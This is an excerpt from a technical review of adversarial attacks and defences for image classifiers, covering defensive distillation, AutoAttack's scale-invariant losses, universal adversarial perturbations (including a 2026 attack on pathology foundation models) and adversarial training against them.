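| Norm | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| ℓ2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

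Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation adds almost no robustness. This slightly understates the gain on CIFAR-10, where the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances rose by about 80%, but the increased ℓ∞ distance of 0.023 is still well within the common budget of 8/255, or 0.031.

They also distilled MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA's success rate dropped quickly as the temperature rose, as in the original experiments, but the average ℓ2 distance to an adversarial image was almost uncorrelated with temperature (ρ = −0.05).

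A final test used no gradients from the distilled network. Carlini and Wagner built perturbations on an ordinary network and raised κ so that the target's logit had to exceed the others by a wider margin. At κ = 40, practically all of these images also fooled the distilled network. κ = 20 was enough for the same result between two ordinary networks.

Dividing the logits by $T$ repaired JSMA, but FGSM still failed on distilled networks after the same change, and Carlini and Wagner could not say why. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) later reported that a targeted gradient-sign attack gets past defensive distillation. The formula $s(p-y)$ may explain why. In a targeted attack, $y$ marks the target class, whose probability is close to zero, so the gradient is about $-s$ for the target and $+s$ for the predicted class. Large logits make this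 gradient larger. The gradient can still vanish if the software rounds the target's probability to zero before taking the logarithm, so two implementations of the same attack may give opposite results.

### Saliency maps on distilled networks

JSMA can rank pixels by their effect on the logits or on the probabilities, and whether it succeeds against a distilled network depends on this choice. Wiyatno and Xu ran both versions of M-JSMA, their variant without a fixed target, on networks distilled at $T = 1$ and $T = 100$. The table gives success rates in per cent.

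| Temperature and saliency map | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1, probabilities | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| T = 1, logits | 100 | 99.9 | 100 |
| T = 100, probabilities | 0.1 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| T = 100, logits | 100 | 99.6 | 100 |

The few successful attacks using probabilities at $T = 100$ changed only two or three values on average, which suggests that those images were already close to being misclassified. The targeted versions of JSMA also succeeded far less often using probabilities (at most 5%) than using logits (at least 95.6%).

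Wiyatno and Xu's result contradicts Carlini and Wagner, who reported that JSMA fails on distilled networks even when it uses logits. They argued that the logit version is weak because it gives equal weight to classes of negligible probability, and that larger logits magnify this weakness. But multiplying every logit by $c$ multiplies both quantities in JSMA's score by $c$, and so every score by $c^2$. The ranking of the pixels stays the same, so scale alone cannot make the logit version fail. The two teams trained different networks, and distillation may have changed more than the scale. Wiyatno and Xu also set no limit on the number of changed pixels and, for targeted attacks, counted only the easiest target for each image.

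### AutoAttack and a loss without a scale

Large logits can also arise in networks whose designers never set a temperature. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, took a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues and divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. They then ran 100 steps of PGD on 1,000 test images at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD hardly worked. Dividing the logits alone gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

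Their remedy was a loss that ignores the scale altogether, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{r - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $r$ is the largest logit of any wrong class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest of all the logits. For the cat picture the loss is (1.0 − 2.0)/(2.0 − 0.1) = −0.53. For the perturbed picture, with logits of 1.2, 1.6 and 0.2, it is 0.29. A positive loss always means that the classifier's label is wrong. Multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by 100, so the loss and its gradient stay the same. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change them either.

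Croce and Hein built DLR into AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two of them use Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss.
- APGD with a targeted form of DLR, aimed in turn at the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
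- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients.

AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds. The Atzmon network classified 81.30% of unperturbed images correctly. Its robust accuracy was 79.67% against APGD with cross-entropy, but 40.22% against AutoAttack. Atzmon and colleagues had reported 43.17%, so the large logits had not made them overestimate robustness by much. Other defences did far worse, including one CIFAR-10 network whose robust accuracy was 89.48% against APGD with cross-entropy and 0.00% against APGD with targeted DLR.

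AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 deterministic models from published defences. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. Targeted DLR was the most dependable of the four attacks. It was at most 12 points behind the best attack on any model, while the cross-entropy attack was up to 89 points behind.

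A loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits only prevents gradient masking caused by that scale. Croce and Hein also tested a network whose outputs jump abruptly as the input changes, which makes its gradients a poor guide to its outputs on nearby images. Its accuracy was 32.34% under APGD with targeted DLR and 20.44% under Square Attack. A longer run of Square Attack, on 500 images, reduced accuracy to 8.0%. This is why AutoAttack includes a method that doesn't use gradients, and why Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences rather than a final one.

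### Scale-invariant attack and training

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, removed the scale in another way. Apart from a constant, the logit of class $k$ is the product of two vectors, the network's last internal features $h$ and the class's weights $W_k$:

$$W_k \cdot h = \|W_k\|\,\|h\|\cos\theta_k$$

SI-PGD, the attack by Xu and colleagues, keeps only the cosine. It runs PGD on the cross-entropy of $\mathrm{softmax}(s\cos\theta)$, where the attacker chooses the logit scale $s$. When they multiplied a network's logits by factors from 0.001 to 1,000, the results of ordinary PGD changed greatly, but those of SI-PGD did not.

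The proof that the gradient cannot vanish covers $s = 1$, where two scaled cosines differ by at most 2. At $s = 60$ they can differ by 120, enough for 32-bit arithmetic to round a probability to zero. On seven robust CIFAR-10 networks, SI-PGD was slightly stronger than PGD with Carlini and Wagner's margin loss, leaving robust accuracy 0.2 to 1.2 points lower.

Xu and colleagues also used the cosines in adversarial training. They generated the training perturbations with SI-PGD and added a second term to the loss:

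$$\beta \cdot \big(-\log \mathrm{softmax}(s(\cos\theta - m\,y))_y\big)$$

In this formula, β is a loss weight and $s$ is a logit scale. The margin $m$ lowers the true class's cosine during training, so the network has to separate the classes more clearly. The next table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, for different values of $s$ when combining the method with TRADES at $m = 0.2$.

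| Logit scale in training | PGD | SI-PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES alone | 55.23 | 52.24 | 50.06 |
| 10 | 58.03 | 53.34 | 50.05 |
| 15 | 58.73 | 54.77 | 50.60 |
| 30 | 58.26 | 56.33 | 50.12 |
| 60 | 57.38 | 58.47 | 49.06 |

Accuracy under SI-PGD keeps rising as the scale grows, by more than six points in all. Under AutoAttack, it rises by half a point at most and falls by one point at $s = 60$. At large scales, then, the training mostly made the network harder for SI-PGD to attack. The other settings had similarly little effect on accuracy under AutoAttack. With $s = 15$, accuracy stayed between 49.36% and 50.60% as the margin changed from 0 to 0.6, and between 49.59% and 50.60% as β changed from 0 to 0.6.

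The run with β = 0 is especially informative because it changes only the attack used in training. Accuracy under PGD rose from 55.23% to 59.59%, while accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 50.06% to 49.59%. Xu and colleagues argued that their gains did not come from gradient masking, citing smooth loss surfaces and tests with gradient-free attacks. Their results on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, support this claim better, since AutoAttack accuracy rose by 0.9 to 2.3 points for all four training methods they tried. On CIFAR-10, with the same small network, it rose for two methods and fell for two.

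### The standard test in 2026

AutoAttack's losses are still the reference. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, April 2026) tries to match the strength of targeted DLR with less computation. The simplest version of its attack computes the first gradient with cross-entropy and then switches to untargeted DLR. The table gives robust accuracy for four networks of the same design at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

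| Data | Cross-entropy | DLR | Cross-entropy, then DLR | Targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.28 | 68.23 | 67.67 | 67.29 |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.06 | 39.59 | 39.00 | 38.81 |
| SVHN | 68.27 | 66.21 | 65.11 | 64.02 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 37.43 | 32.52 | 31.44 | 31.28 |

On CIFAR-10, the combined attack took 276 seconds and targeted DLR took 1,938. Starting with DLR and switching to cross-entropy worked worse than using DLR throughout. Even on these adversarially trained networks, evaluating with cross-entropy alone would overstate robust accuracy by three to six points.

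## Universal perturbations, from 2016

JSMA and PGD compute a new perturbation for every image. An attacker using a universal perturbation computes one pattern in advance from a sample of images, then only has to add it to each new image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* that such patterns exist for six ImageNet networks, at a size people barely notice.

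### The definition and the original algorithm

With $f(x)$ for the predicted label, as before, and μ for the distribution of natural images, a perturbation $v$ is universal if it meets two conditions:

$$\|v\|_p \le \xi, \qquad \Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big(f(x+v) \neq f(x)\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

Here ξ is the budget, which other papers usually write as ε, and δ is the share of images that may keep their labels. The second condition therefore sets a minimum fooling rate of $1-\delta$.

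The algorithm starts with $v = 0$ and goes through a set of sample images one at a time:

1. If $v$ already changes the image's label, skip the image.
2. Otherwise find the smallest extra push $r$, in ℓ2 norm, for which $x+v+r$ gets a new label.
3. Add $r$ to $v$, then project $v$ back to the nearest point within the budget.
4. After each pass over the sample, stop if the fooling rate has reached the target. If not, start another pass.

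For step 2, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used DeepFool, which attacks one image at a time. It treats the nearest boundary between two labels as flat, steps straight towards it, and repeats until the label changes.

In an invented example, three images have two pixels each, and the perturbation $v = (v_1, v_2)$ has an ℓ∞ budget of 3. Each image has one straight boundary, so its label changes when $v$ reaches a certain line.

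| Image | Label changes when | v before | Smallest push | v after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | v₁ ≥ 2 | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| B | v₁ + v₂ ≥ 4 | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |
| C | v₁ + 2v₂ ≥ 10 | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (3, 3) |

The push for C takes $v$ to (4, 3), and the projection moves it back to (3, 3). A and B now have new labels, but C keeps its original label because $3 + 2 \times 3$ is only 9. No perturbation within the budget gives more than 9, so further passes would not help. The fooling rate is 67%, so the algorithm would stop here if the target were 60%. With more images, a push for one can also move $v$ back across the boundary for another, and the algorithm then has to revisit that image.

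The algorithm looks for any perturbation that meets the two conditions, and many do. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the sample five times and got five patterns for GoogLeNet that looked alike but were nearly perpendicular to each other, with normalised inner products of at most 0.1.

### Results on ImageNet

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built each perturbation from 10,000 training images, ten per class, and tested it on the 50,000 validation images. They limited its ℓ∞ norm to ξ = 10 on the 0–255 scale. The table gives fooling rates in per cent. Each row is the network used to compute the perturbation, and each column is the network under attack.

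| Made on | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet | CaffeNet | VGG-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 78.3 | 73.1 | 63.4 | 56.5 | 55.8 | 63.4 |
| VGG-19 | 73.5 | 77.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 57.2 | 64.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 47.0 | 45.5 | 84.0 | 50.5 | 46.3 | 46.3 |
| GoogLeNet | 39.2 | 39.8 | 45.5 | 78.9 | 43.8 | 46.2 |
| CaffeNet | 39.9 | 39.9 | 48.0 | 47.7 | 93.3 | 74.0 |
| VGG-F | 42.1 | 42.1 | 47.4 | 48.4 | 71.8 | 93.7 |

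The perturbations changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of labels on the networks they were computed on. They transferred best between networks of similar design, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19, but even the weakest transfer changed 39.2% of labels. VGG-19 would be a good starting point for an attacker who knows nothing about the target, because its perturbation changed more than half of the labels on every other network.

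For GoogLeNet, 500 images were enough to compute a universal perturbation with a fooling rate above 30%, although a sample that small leaves at least half of the 1,000 classes without an example.

The new labels followed a pattern. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph for GoogLeNet with an arrow from each class to the label that most of its perturbed images received. The graph consisted of separate pieces, and in each piece most arrows pointed to a single label. Nothing in the algorithm requires such dominant labels. They guessed that these labels occupy large regions of the space of images, which would make them easy to reach from many different images.

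### Correlated boundaries

The first explanation of universal perturbations was that the decision boundaries near different images have some geometry in common. If the boundaries faced in unrelated directions, no single direction would cross many of them, and the best universal perturbation would have to be about as long as a random one with the same effect. That length grows as $\sqrt{d}\,\|r\|_2$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values and $r$ is the smallest perturbation that changes the classification of a given image. For most ImageNet images it is about 20,000, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues needed an ℓ2 norm of only 2,000.

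"Universal adversarial perturbations" computes the smallest perturbation that changes the network's label for each of many validation images. Each perturbation vector meets the decision boundary at a right angle, so it shows which way the boundary faces at that point. The paper scales these vectors to length one, makes them the columns of a matrix and computes its singular values, which measure how strongly the columns line up along a few shared directions. The values drop much faster than they do for random vectors, which means that most of the perturbation vectors lie close to a subspace of few dimensions.

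A perturbation drawn from that subspace should then cross many boundaries without being optimised. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took a random vector of length 2,000 from the span of the first 100 singular vectors, in a space of more than 150,000 dimensions. It changed the labels of nearly 38% of new images, against 10% for a random vector of the same length from the whole space. The algorithm's perturbation changed 85%. Shared directions therefore explain a good part of the effect, but a large part comes from choosing well among them. The subspace also explains why a few hundred images are enough, since a small sample covers most of its directions.

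*A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) summarises two later lines of work that extend this account. In 2017, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared flat and curved models of the boundary and found that boundaries with positive curvature explain universal perturbations better. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2018) built perturbations directly from the singular vectors of the derivatives of a network's internal features. With only 64 images, they reached a 60% fooling rate on VGG-19.

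### The perturbation as a feature

The rival account starts from the perturbation. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020), Zhang, Benz and colleagues fed a network the image alone, the perturbation alone and the sum of the two, then measured how strongly the logits for each part correlate with the logits for the sum. The part with the higher correlation contributes more to the network's output.

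They first tried the measure on pairs of ordinary photographs. In 445 of 1,000 pairs, the sum of the two pictures received the label of one of them, and that picture had the higher correlation 96% of the time. They then added to images a universal perturbation for VGG-19 that targeted the class "sea lion". The logits of the sum correlated strongly with those of the perturbation, and their correlation with the logits of the image was close to zero. An untargeted universal perturbation also dominated the image, though less strongly. Per-image perturbations did not dominate. On their own they affected the network much as noise would, and they only worked together with the image they were made for.

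Zhang and colleagues concluded that a universal perturbation is a strong feature of some class, and that the image acts as background noise. If so, an attacker should not need the network's training images. In their tests, targeted perturbations built on three unrelated photo collections worked almost as well as those built on ImageNet. On VGG-16, for example, perturbations built on Pascal VOC gave a fooling rate of 92.2%, and 74.7% of the images received the target label. However, plain white images and Gaussian noise worked less well as backgrounds, so the background matters to some extent and is not merely noise.

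Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, compared targeted universal and per-image perturbations made with the same PGD procedure on a ten-class version of ImageNet. The universal ones contained recognisable pieces of the target class, such as the heads of birds and dogs. When the team tested random 80 × 80 patches of them separately, the most effective patches also looked most like the target. Universal perturbations still worked to some extent when shifted sideways or up, but per-image ones were no better than chance (10%) when shifted by more than eight pixels.

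One might expect such patterns to carry more information about the class, but they carry less. Park and colleagues borrowed a test from Andrew Ilyas and colleagues: give every training image a random new label, add a perturbation that targets this label, train a new network on the result and measure its accuracy on ordinary images. Since the pictures themselves no longer match their labels, the network can learn only from the perturbations. It reached 74.5% accuracy with per-image perturbations and 23.2% with universal ones. The loss grew with the number of images that had to share a perturbation:

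| Images sharing one perturbation | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5% |
| 2 | 57.1% |
| 8 | 57.4% |
| 16 | 34.3% |
| 32 | 21.8% |
| 256 | 19.1% |

Universal perturbations also transferred less often than per-image ones in this study. Park and colleagues counted only images that received the target label, while the table of six networks includes any change of label, so this result is consistent with the high transfer rates in the table.

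The two accounts are more compatible than their authors suggest. The normal to a decision boundary is the direction that raises one class's logit fastest relative to another's. If many images share that direction, moving along it adds a pattern to which the network responds in the same way whatever the picture shows, which is what the rival account calls a feature. Dominant labels are consistent with both accounts. However, the experiments of Park and colleagues indicate that the pattern may be a strong feature for the network that produced it while capturing little that is true of the class in general.

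### Gradient ascent on a clipped loss

The original algorithm is slow, because it runs DeepFool on one image after another. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, also noted that nothing guarantees it will converge. They replaced it with an ordinary optimisation problem, maximising the average loss over $N$ sample images:

$$\max_{\|v\|_p \le \varepsilon} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min\{J(x_i+v, y_i),\, \beta\}$$

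Maximising the sum of the losses gives the same answer, since $N$ is fixed. The attack is PGD, except that all images share one perturbation, so each step uses the average gradient of a small batch. The perturbation now accumulates the signs of these batch gradients instead of pushes over the boundary.

The loss is capped at β because cross-entropy has no upper limit. One pattern might raise the losses of four images to 40, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and another might raise all four to 3. The first has the higher average, 10.1 against 3, but probably changes only one label, while the second probably changes all four. With β = 9 the averages become 2.3 and 3, so the second pattern scores higher. An image whose loss is above the cap also has a gradient of zero, so further updates depend only on the other images. A loss of 9 means that the network gives the true class a probability of about 0.0001, so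 raising it further would gain nothing. On the Inception-V3 network, β = 9 gave a stronger attack than no cap.

Shafahi and colleagues ran both methods for ten passes over the same 5,000 ImageNet images, with an ℓ∞ budget of 10. They reported accuracy on validation images instead of the fooling rate. Inception-V1 is another name for GoogLeNet.

| | Inception-V1 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without attack | 69.7% | 70.9% |
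| Accuracy, original algorithm | 40.7% | 36.0% |
| Accuracy, gradient ascent | 19.8% | 22.5% |
| Time, original algorithm | 9,856 s | 6,076 s |
| Time, gradient ascent | 482 s | 953 s |

The original algorithm might have caught up with more passes, so the accuracies partly reflect its slowness. The choice of optimiser also mattered. Plain gradient steps reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 42.6%, while sign steps reduced it to 13.8%, about the same as with two optimisers that use momentum.

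### Attacks without training images, and generators

An attacker may have the network but not the pictures it was trained on. The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes several methods for this case. Fast Feature Fool, from 2017, uses no images. It looks for a pattern that makes the neurons in every layer respond as strongly as possible, on the assumption that this will drown out the response to a real picture. GD-UAP develops the same idea and also works on networks that outline objects or estimate depth.

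A third method, AAA, makes substitutes for the missing images. It starts from noise and adjusts the image until the network confidently assigns it to some class, repeating this for other classes. It then trains a second network, a generator, to produce perturbations that work on these synthetic images.

Generators can also learn from real images. NAG feeds random numbers to a generator, adds the resulting pattern to training images and passes them to the target network, whose parameters stay fixed. One term of the loss favours patterns that lower the network's confidence in its original predictions, and another favours patterns that differ from one another, so the generator learns to produce many perturbations. GAP turns a fixed random pattern into a perturbation and scales it to stay within the size limit. In all of these methods, gradients update the generator's weights, and the trained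 generator produces the perturbation.

The survey collects white-box fooling rates on ImageNet, mostly from the original papers. The last two rows are for the 2020 feature study's method, which updates the perturbation directly.

| Method | What it accumulates | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original algorithm | Smallest pushes, image by image | 78.9 | 78.3 | 77.8 | 84.0 |
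| Fast Feature Fool | Gradients of layer responses | 56.4 | 47.1 | 43.6 | – |
| GD-UAP | Gradients of layer responses | 71.4 | 63.1 | 64.7 | 37.3 |
| AAA | Generator updates, synthetic images | 75.3 | 71.6 | 72.8 | 60.7 |
| GAP | Generator updates, training images | 82.7 | 83.7 | 80.1 | – |
| NAG | Generator updates, training images | 90.4 | 77.6 | 83.8 | 87.2 |
| Direct, unrelated photographs | Batch gradients | 76.8 | 92.2 | 91.6 | 79.9 |
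| Direct, training images | Batch gradients | 88.9 | 94.3 | 95.0 | 90.1 |

Direct updates with unrelated photographs beat every method that used no real images, and on the two VGG networks they also beat both generators that had access to the training set. An attacker who can download some photographs therefore has little to gain from a method that avoids them. A 2021 follow-up replaced the photographs with artificial jigsaw patterns and still reached 89.5% on VGG-16 and 65.4% on ResNet-152. Since white images and Gaussian noise had done worse, the background seems to need some structure but not real objects.

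### Adding gradients before taking the sign

Different images pull a shared perturbation in different directions, and the sign function makes this worse by throwing away the size of each pull. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation*, illustrate the problem with four pixels and two successive gradients:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
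|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gradient | −0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Second gradient | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| Sum of the two signs | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Sum of the two gradients | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.69 |

Pixels 1 and 4 matter most, yet after two sign steps they are back at their starting values. Adding the gradients before taking the sign would move all four pixels in the right direction.

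Larger batches average out some of the disagreement, but Liu and colleagues argue that they also lead to sharp peaks of the loss, where a pattern works well on the sample and worse on new images. Their method, stochastic gradient aggregation (SGA), keeps the batches small. For VGG-16, it draws 100 batches of ten from a set of 250 images. The gradient from each batch moves a temporary copy of the perturbation by one sign step, so the next gradient is computed at a slightly different point. SGA then discards the copy, adds up the 100 gradients and uses the sum to update the original perturbation by a single sign step.

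This requires many more gradient computations for every real step, and the extra computation alone could explain an improvement. Liu and colleagues therefore tested a version that kept the temporary copy but ignored the summed gradients. It used the same number of gradients and did clearly worse.

At a budget of 10/255, SGA with momentum in the inner steps reached an average white-box fooling rate of 95.9% over five ImageNet networks. Without that momentum, it averaged 95.3%. With only 500 images, SGA averaged 78.6%, compared with 63.0% for ordinary gradient ascent.

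### Moving the network as well

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, make the task harder on purpose. Their method, DM-UAP, changes both the network and the images before it computes each gradient:

$$\max_{\|v\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\theta_i^*, x_i^* + v, y_i), \qquad (\theta_i^*, x_i^*) = \arg\min_{\substack{\|\theta'-\theta\|_2 \le \rho \\ \|x'-x_i\|_2 \le r}} J(\theta', x', y_i)$$

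The inner minimisation finds nearby parameters $\theta'$ and a nearby image $x'$ that make the network's confidence in the label as high as possible. The perturbation must then overcome that confidence. In practice, DM-UAP processes a whole batch at once, taking ten steps on the parameters, then ten on the images, then one on the perturbation. It returns to the original network for the next batch. The limits ρ and $r$ start small and grow over the 20 passes. The perturbation accumulates gradients from many slightly different networks, which should help it work on networks the attacker has never seen.

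White-box attacks have little room left to improve. DM-UAP averaged 95.92% over the same five networks as SGA. Zhang and colleagues compare this with the 94.98% they got when they ran SGA themselves, but Liu and colleagues had reported 95.93% for SGA with momentum, which DM-UAP's optimiser also uses.

DM-UAP's advantage over SGA is clearer when images are scarce. Zhang and colleagues made perturbations on each of the five networks and averaged the fooling rates over all five. DM-UAP beat SGA by about 2.8 percentage points with 10,000 images and by 12.1 with 500. On GoogLeNet, 500 images now give a white-box fooling rate of 88.1%. The 2016 paper reported a little over 30% for its algorithm, and the SGA and DM-UAP teams got only 16 to 17% when they ran it again.

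DM-UAP also transfers better from vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, to older convolutional networks. Perturbations made on the transformer ViT-B had an average fooling rate of 54.6% on the five networks, against 45.5% for SGA. DM-UAP needs about 1.6 times SGA's computing time, but an attacker has to compute the perturbation only once.

### Search without gradients

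All the methods so far need gradients. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (Wang, Khosravy and colleagues, 2026) uses an evolutionary search, which needs only the network's predictions. The search keeps a population of 50 candidate patterns and scores each by the share of a 64-image batch that the network misclassifies, minus a penalty if the pattern is too large. High-scoring patterns become parents, and each child takes every pixel value at random from one parent or the other. A few values then change at random. The batch changes every four generations to prevent the patterns from fitting only one set of images.

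After 64 generations on GoogLeNet, the resulting pattern lowered that network's accuracy from 69.8% to 40.6%. The same pattern, unchanged, also lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 30.9% and that of the transformer ViT-B/16 from 81.1% to 58.2%. An earlier evolutionary attack had needed 1,408 generations and a much more visible pattern to bring GoogLeNet down to 44.6%.

The search shrank the pattern much more than it raised the error rate. In the first generation, the patterns were mostly random noise and already caused an error rate of 51.6% on a batch. By the last generation, the error rate was 54.7%, while the ℓ2 norm had dropped from about 110 to about 40. The attack penalises the size of the whole pattern and has no fixed ℓ∞ budget of 10, so its results are not directly comparable with those of the gradient methods. Gradient ascent, which left GoogLeNet with an accuracy of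 19.8%, remains the better choice for an attacker who can compute gradients.

### Pathology models in 2026

Most research on universal perturbations still uses ImageNet networks from 2012 to 2015. In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) attacked current medical systems. A pathology foundation model is a large network, trained on up to millions of tissue slides, that turns an image into a list of numbers called features. Hospitals or researchers can train a small classifier on these features for a particular task.

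The UTAP attack looks for one pattern that minimises the cosine similarity between the features of the original and perturbed images, without aiming at any label. During the search, it hides random parts of the input and switches off parts of the network's attention so that the pattern does not rely on the quirks of one model. The ℓ∞ limit was 20, twice the usual value on ImageNet.

Wang and colleagues made the pattern on the model UNI2-h and tested it on images of nine types of colorectal tissue. On images not used to make the pattern, accuracy dropped from 97.37% to 12.27%, about the same as random guessing. The same pattern lowered the accuracy of two other models, Virchow2 from 97.23% to 25.52% and Prov-GigaPath from 96.42% to 48.69%. It also worked on convolutional networks, although UNI2-h is a transformer.

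The team then varied how many images had to share a pattern, still on UNI2-h:

| Perturbation | Accuracy on images used to make it | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| One per image | 0.00% | 95.00% |
| One per tissue type | 1.42% | 29.80% |
| One for all images | 14.10% | 12.27% |

Per-image perturbations always fooled the network on the images they were made for but had almost no effect on others, as the feature account would predict. When Wang and colleagues replaced the cosine objective with the usual cross-entropy, the attack became weaker and transferred less well. With the cosine, the features of all perturbed images collapsed into one tight cluster, so the network could hardly distinguish between tissues, but no single wrong label dominated as it had on GoogLeNet.

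Damage to whole-slide diagnosis was smaller. SlideChat, an assistant that answers questions about an entire slide, combines features from many small images. Wang and colleagues used the model that supplies those features to make a new pattern, then added it to every small image. Accuracy in predicting whether a tumour has oestrogen receptors fell from 79.3% to 60.6%, but accuracy across all diagnostic tasks fell only from 54.2% to 49.1%.

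## Defences against universal perturbations, from 2016

An attacker using a universal perturbation has to choose one pattern before seeing the images, which should make defence easier. But an ordinary network is vulnerable to many such patterns, and training it to resist some can leave it open to others. A fair test of a defence therefore uses a new perturbation computed for the defended network.

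In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested the first defence, which was to train a network further on perturbed images. They computed ten perturbations for VGG-F, an ImageNet network, and trained it for five more epochs, or passes through the training images. Each image had a 50% chance of receiving one of the ten perturbations, scaled to the smallest size that changed the image's label. A new perturbation computed for the retrained network, with an ℓ∞ budget of 10 out of 255, had a fooling rate of 76.2%, compared with 93.7% before the extra training. When they repeated the procedure with ten more perturbations computed for the retrained network, the fooling rate rose to 80.0%. Further rounds did not reduce it below 76.2%.

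### Why a fixed pool fails

Ten patterns cover at most ten directions in a space of more than 150,000 dimensions, so the network can learn to ignore those ten and remain sensitive to the many others. The pool also goes out of date as training changes the network's weights. A pattern that was highly effective at the start may soon have little effect, and further training on it teaches the network little. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, blame this kind of overfitting for the weakness of the early defences.

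A good universal perturbation can take thousands of gradient steps to compute, so recomputing it after every change to the weights would take a lot of computation. The three training methods below keep the perturbations up to date with less.

### A game with a growing pool

Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues (2018), in *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, treat the problem as a game between two players. One chooses a classifier to make the loss small, and the other chooses a universal perturbation to make it large. Their method adapts fictitious play, an algorithm from 1951 in which each player responds to the average of the opponent's past moves:

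1. Find a perturbation that raises the average loss of all the classifiers trained so far.
2. Train a new classifier to minimise its average loss over the clean images and all the perturbations found so far.
3. Repeat both steps. At the end, answer each query with a classifier picked at random from the whole collection.

Storing every classifier would take too much memory, so Pérolat and colleagues train a single network to approximate the collection. Its loss is the average of the losses that the successive classifiers would have minimised. The early classifiers would have been trained only on clean images or the first few perturbations, so this average gives more weight to older data. With two perturbations in the pool, the clean images have 71% of the weight, the older perturbation 21% and the newer one 8%.

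The ℓ∞ budgets were 16 out of 255 on CIFAR-10, 8 on its 100-class counterpart CIFAR-100 and 24 on ImageNet. Each test used the newest perturbation, before the network had trained on it. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under attack almost matched accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, training with the game lowered clean accuracy slightly, but less than ordinary adversarial training with PGD did. The PGD-trained network had no robustness to universal perturbations, which Pérolat and colleagues attributed to the unusually large budget.

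The test perturbations were new to the network but came from the same gradient method as the training ones, so the experiments provide little evidence about other universal attacks with the same budget. Pérolat and colleagues separately ran the game against adversarial patches, which are visible stickers that can appear anywhere in the picture. This improved robustness to patches on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

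### Sharing a perturbation within a group

Shared adversarial training, the method of Mummadi and colleagues, never computes a full universal perturbation. It changes one part of ordinary adversarial training:

1. Split each batch of images into groups of $s$.
2. Run a few steps of PGD with one perturbation per group, using the average gradient of the group's images.
3. Add each perturbation to all the images in its group.
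4. Update the weights on a mixture of perturbed and clean images, with a loss weight σ on the perturbed part and 1 − σ on the clean part.

With $s = 1$ this is ordinary per-image adversarial training. Larger groups bring it closer to training against universal perturbations, because each perturbation has to work on more images at once. The amount of computation hardly changes, since every PGD step still computes one gradient per image.

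Suppose a group has two images, and the attacker can choose between three patterns. The invented losses are:

| Pattern | Loss on image A | Loss on image B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Q | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| R | 2 | 2 | 2 |

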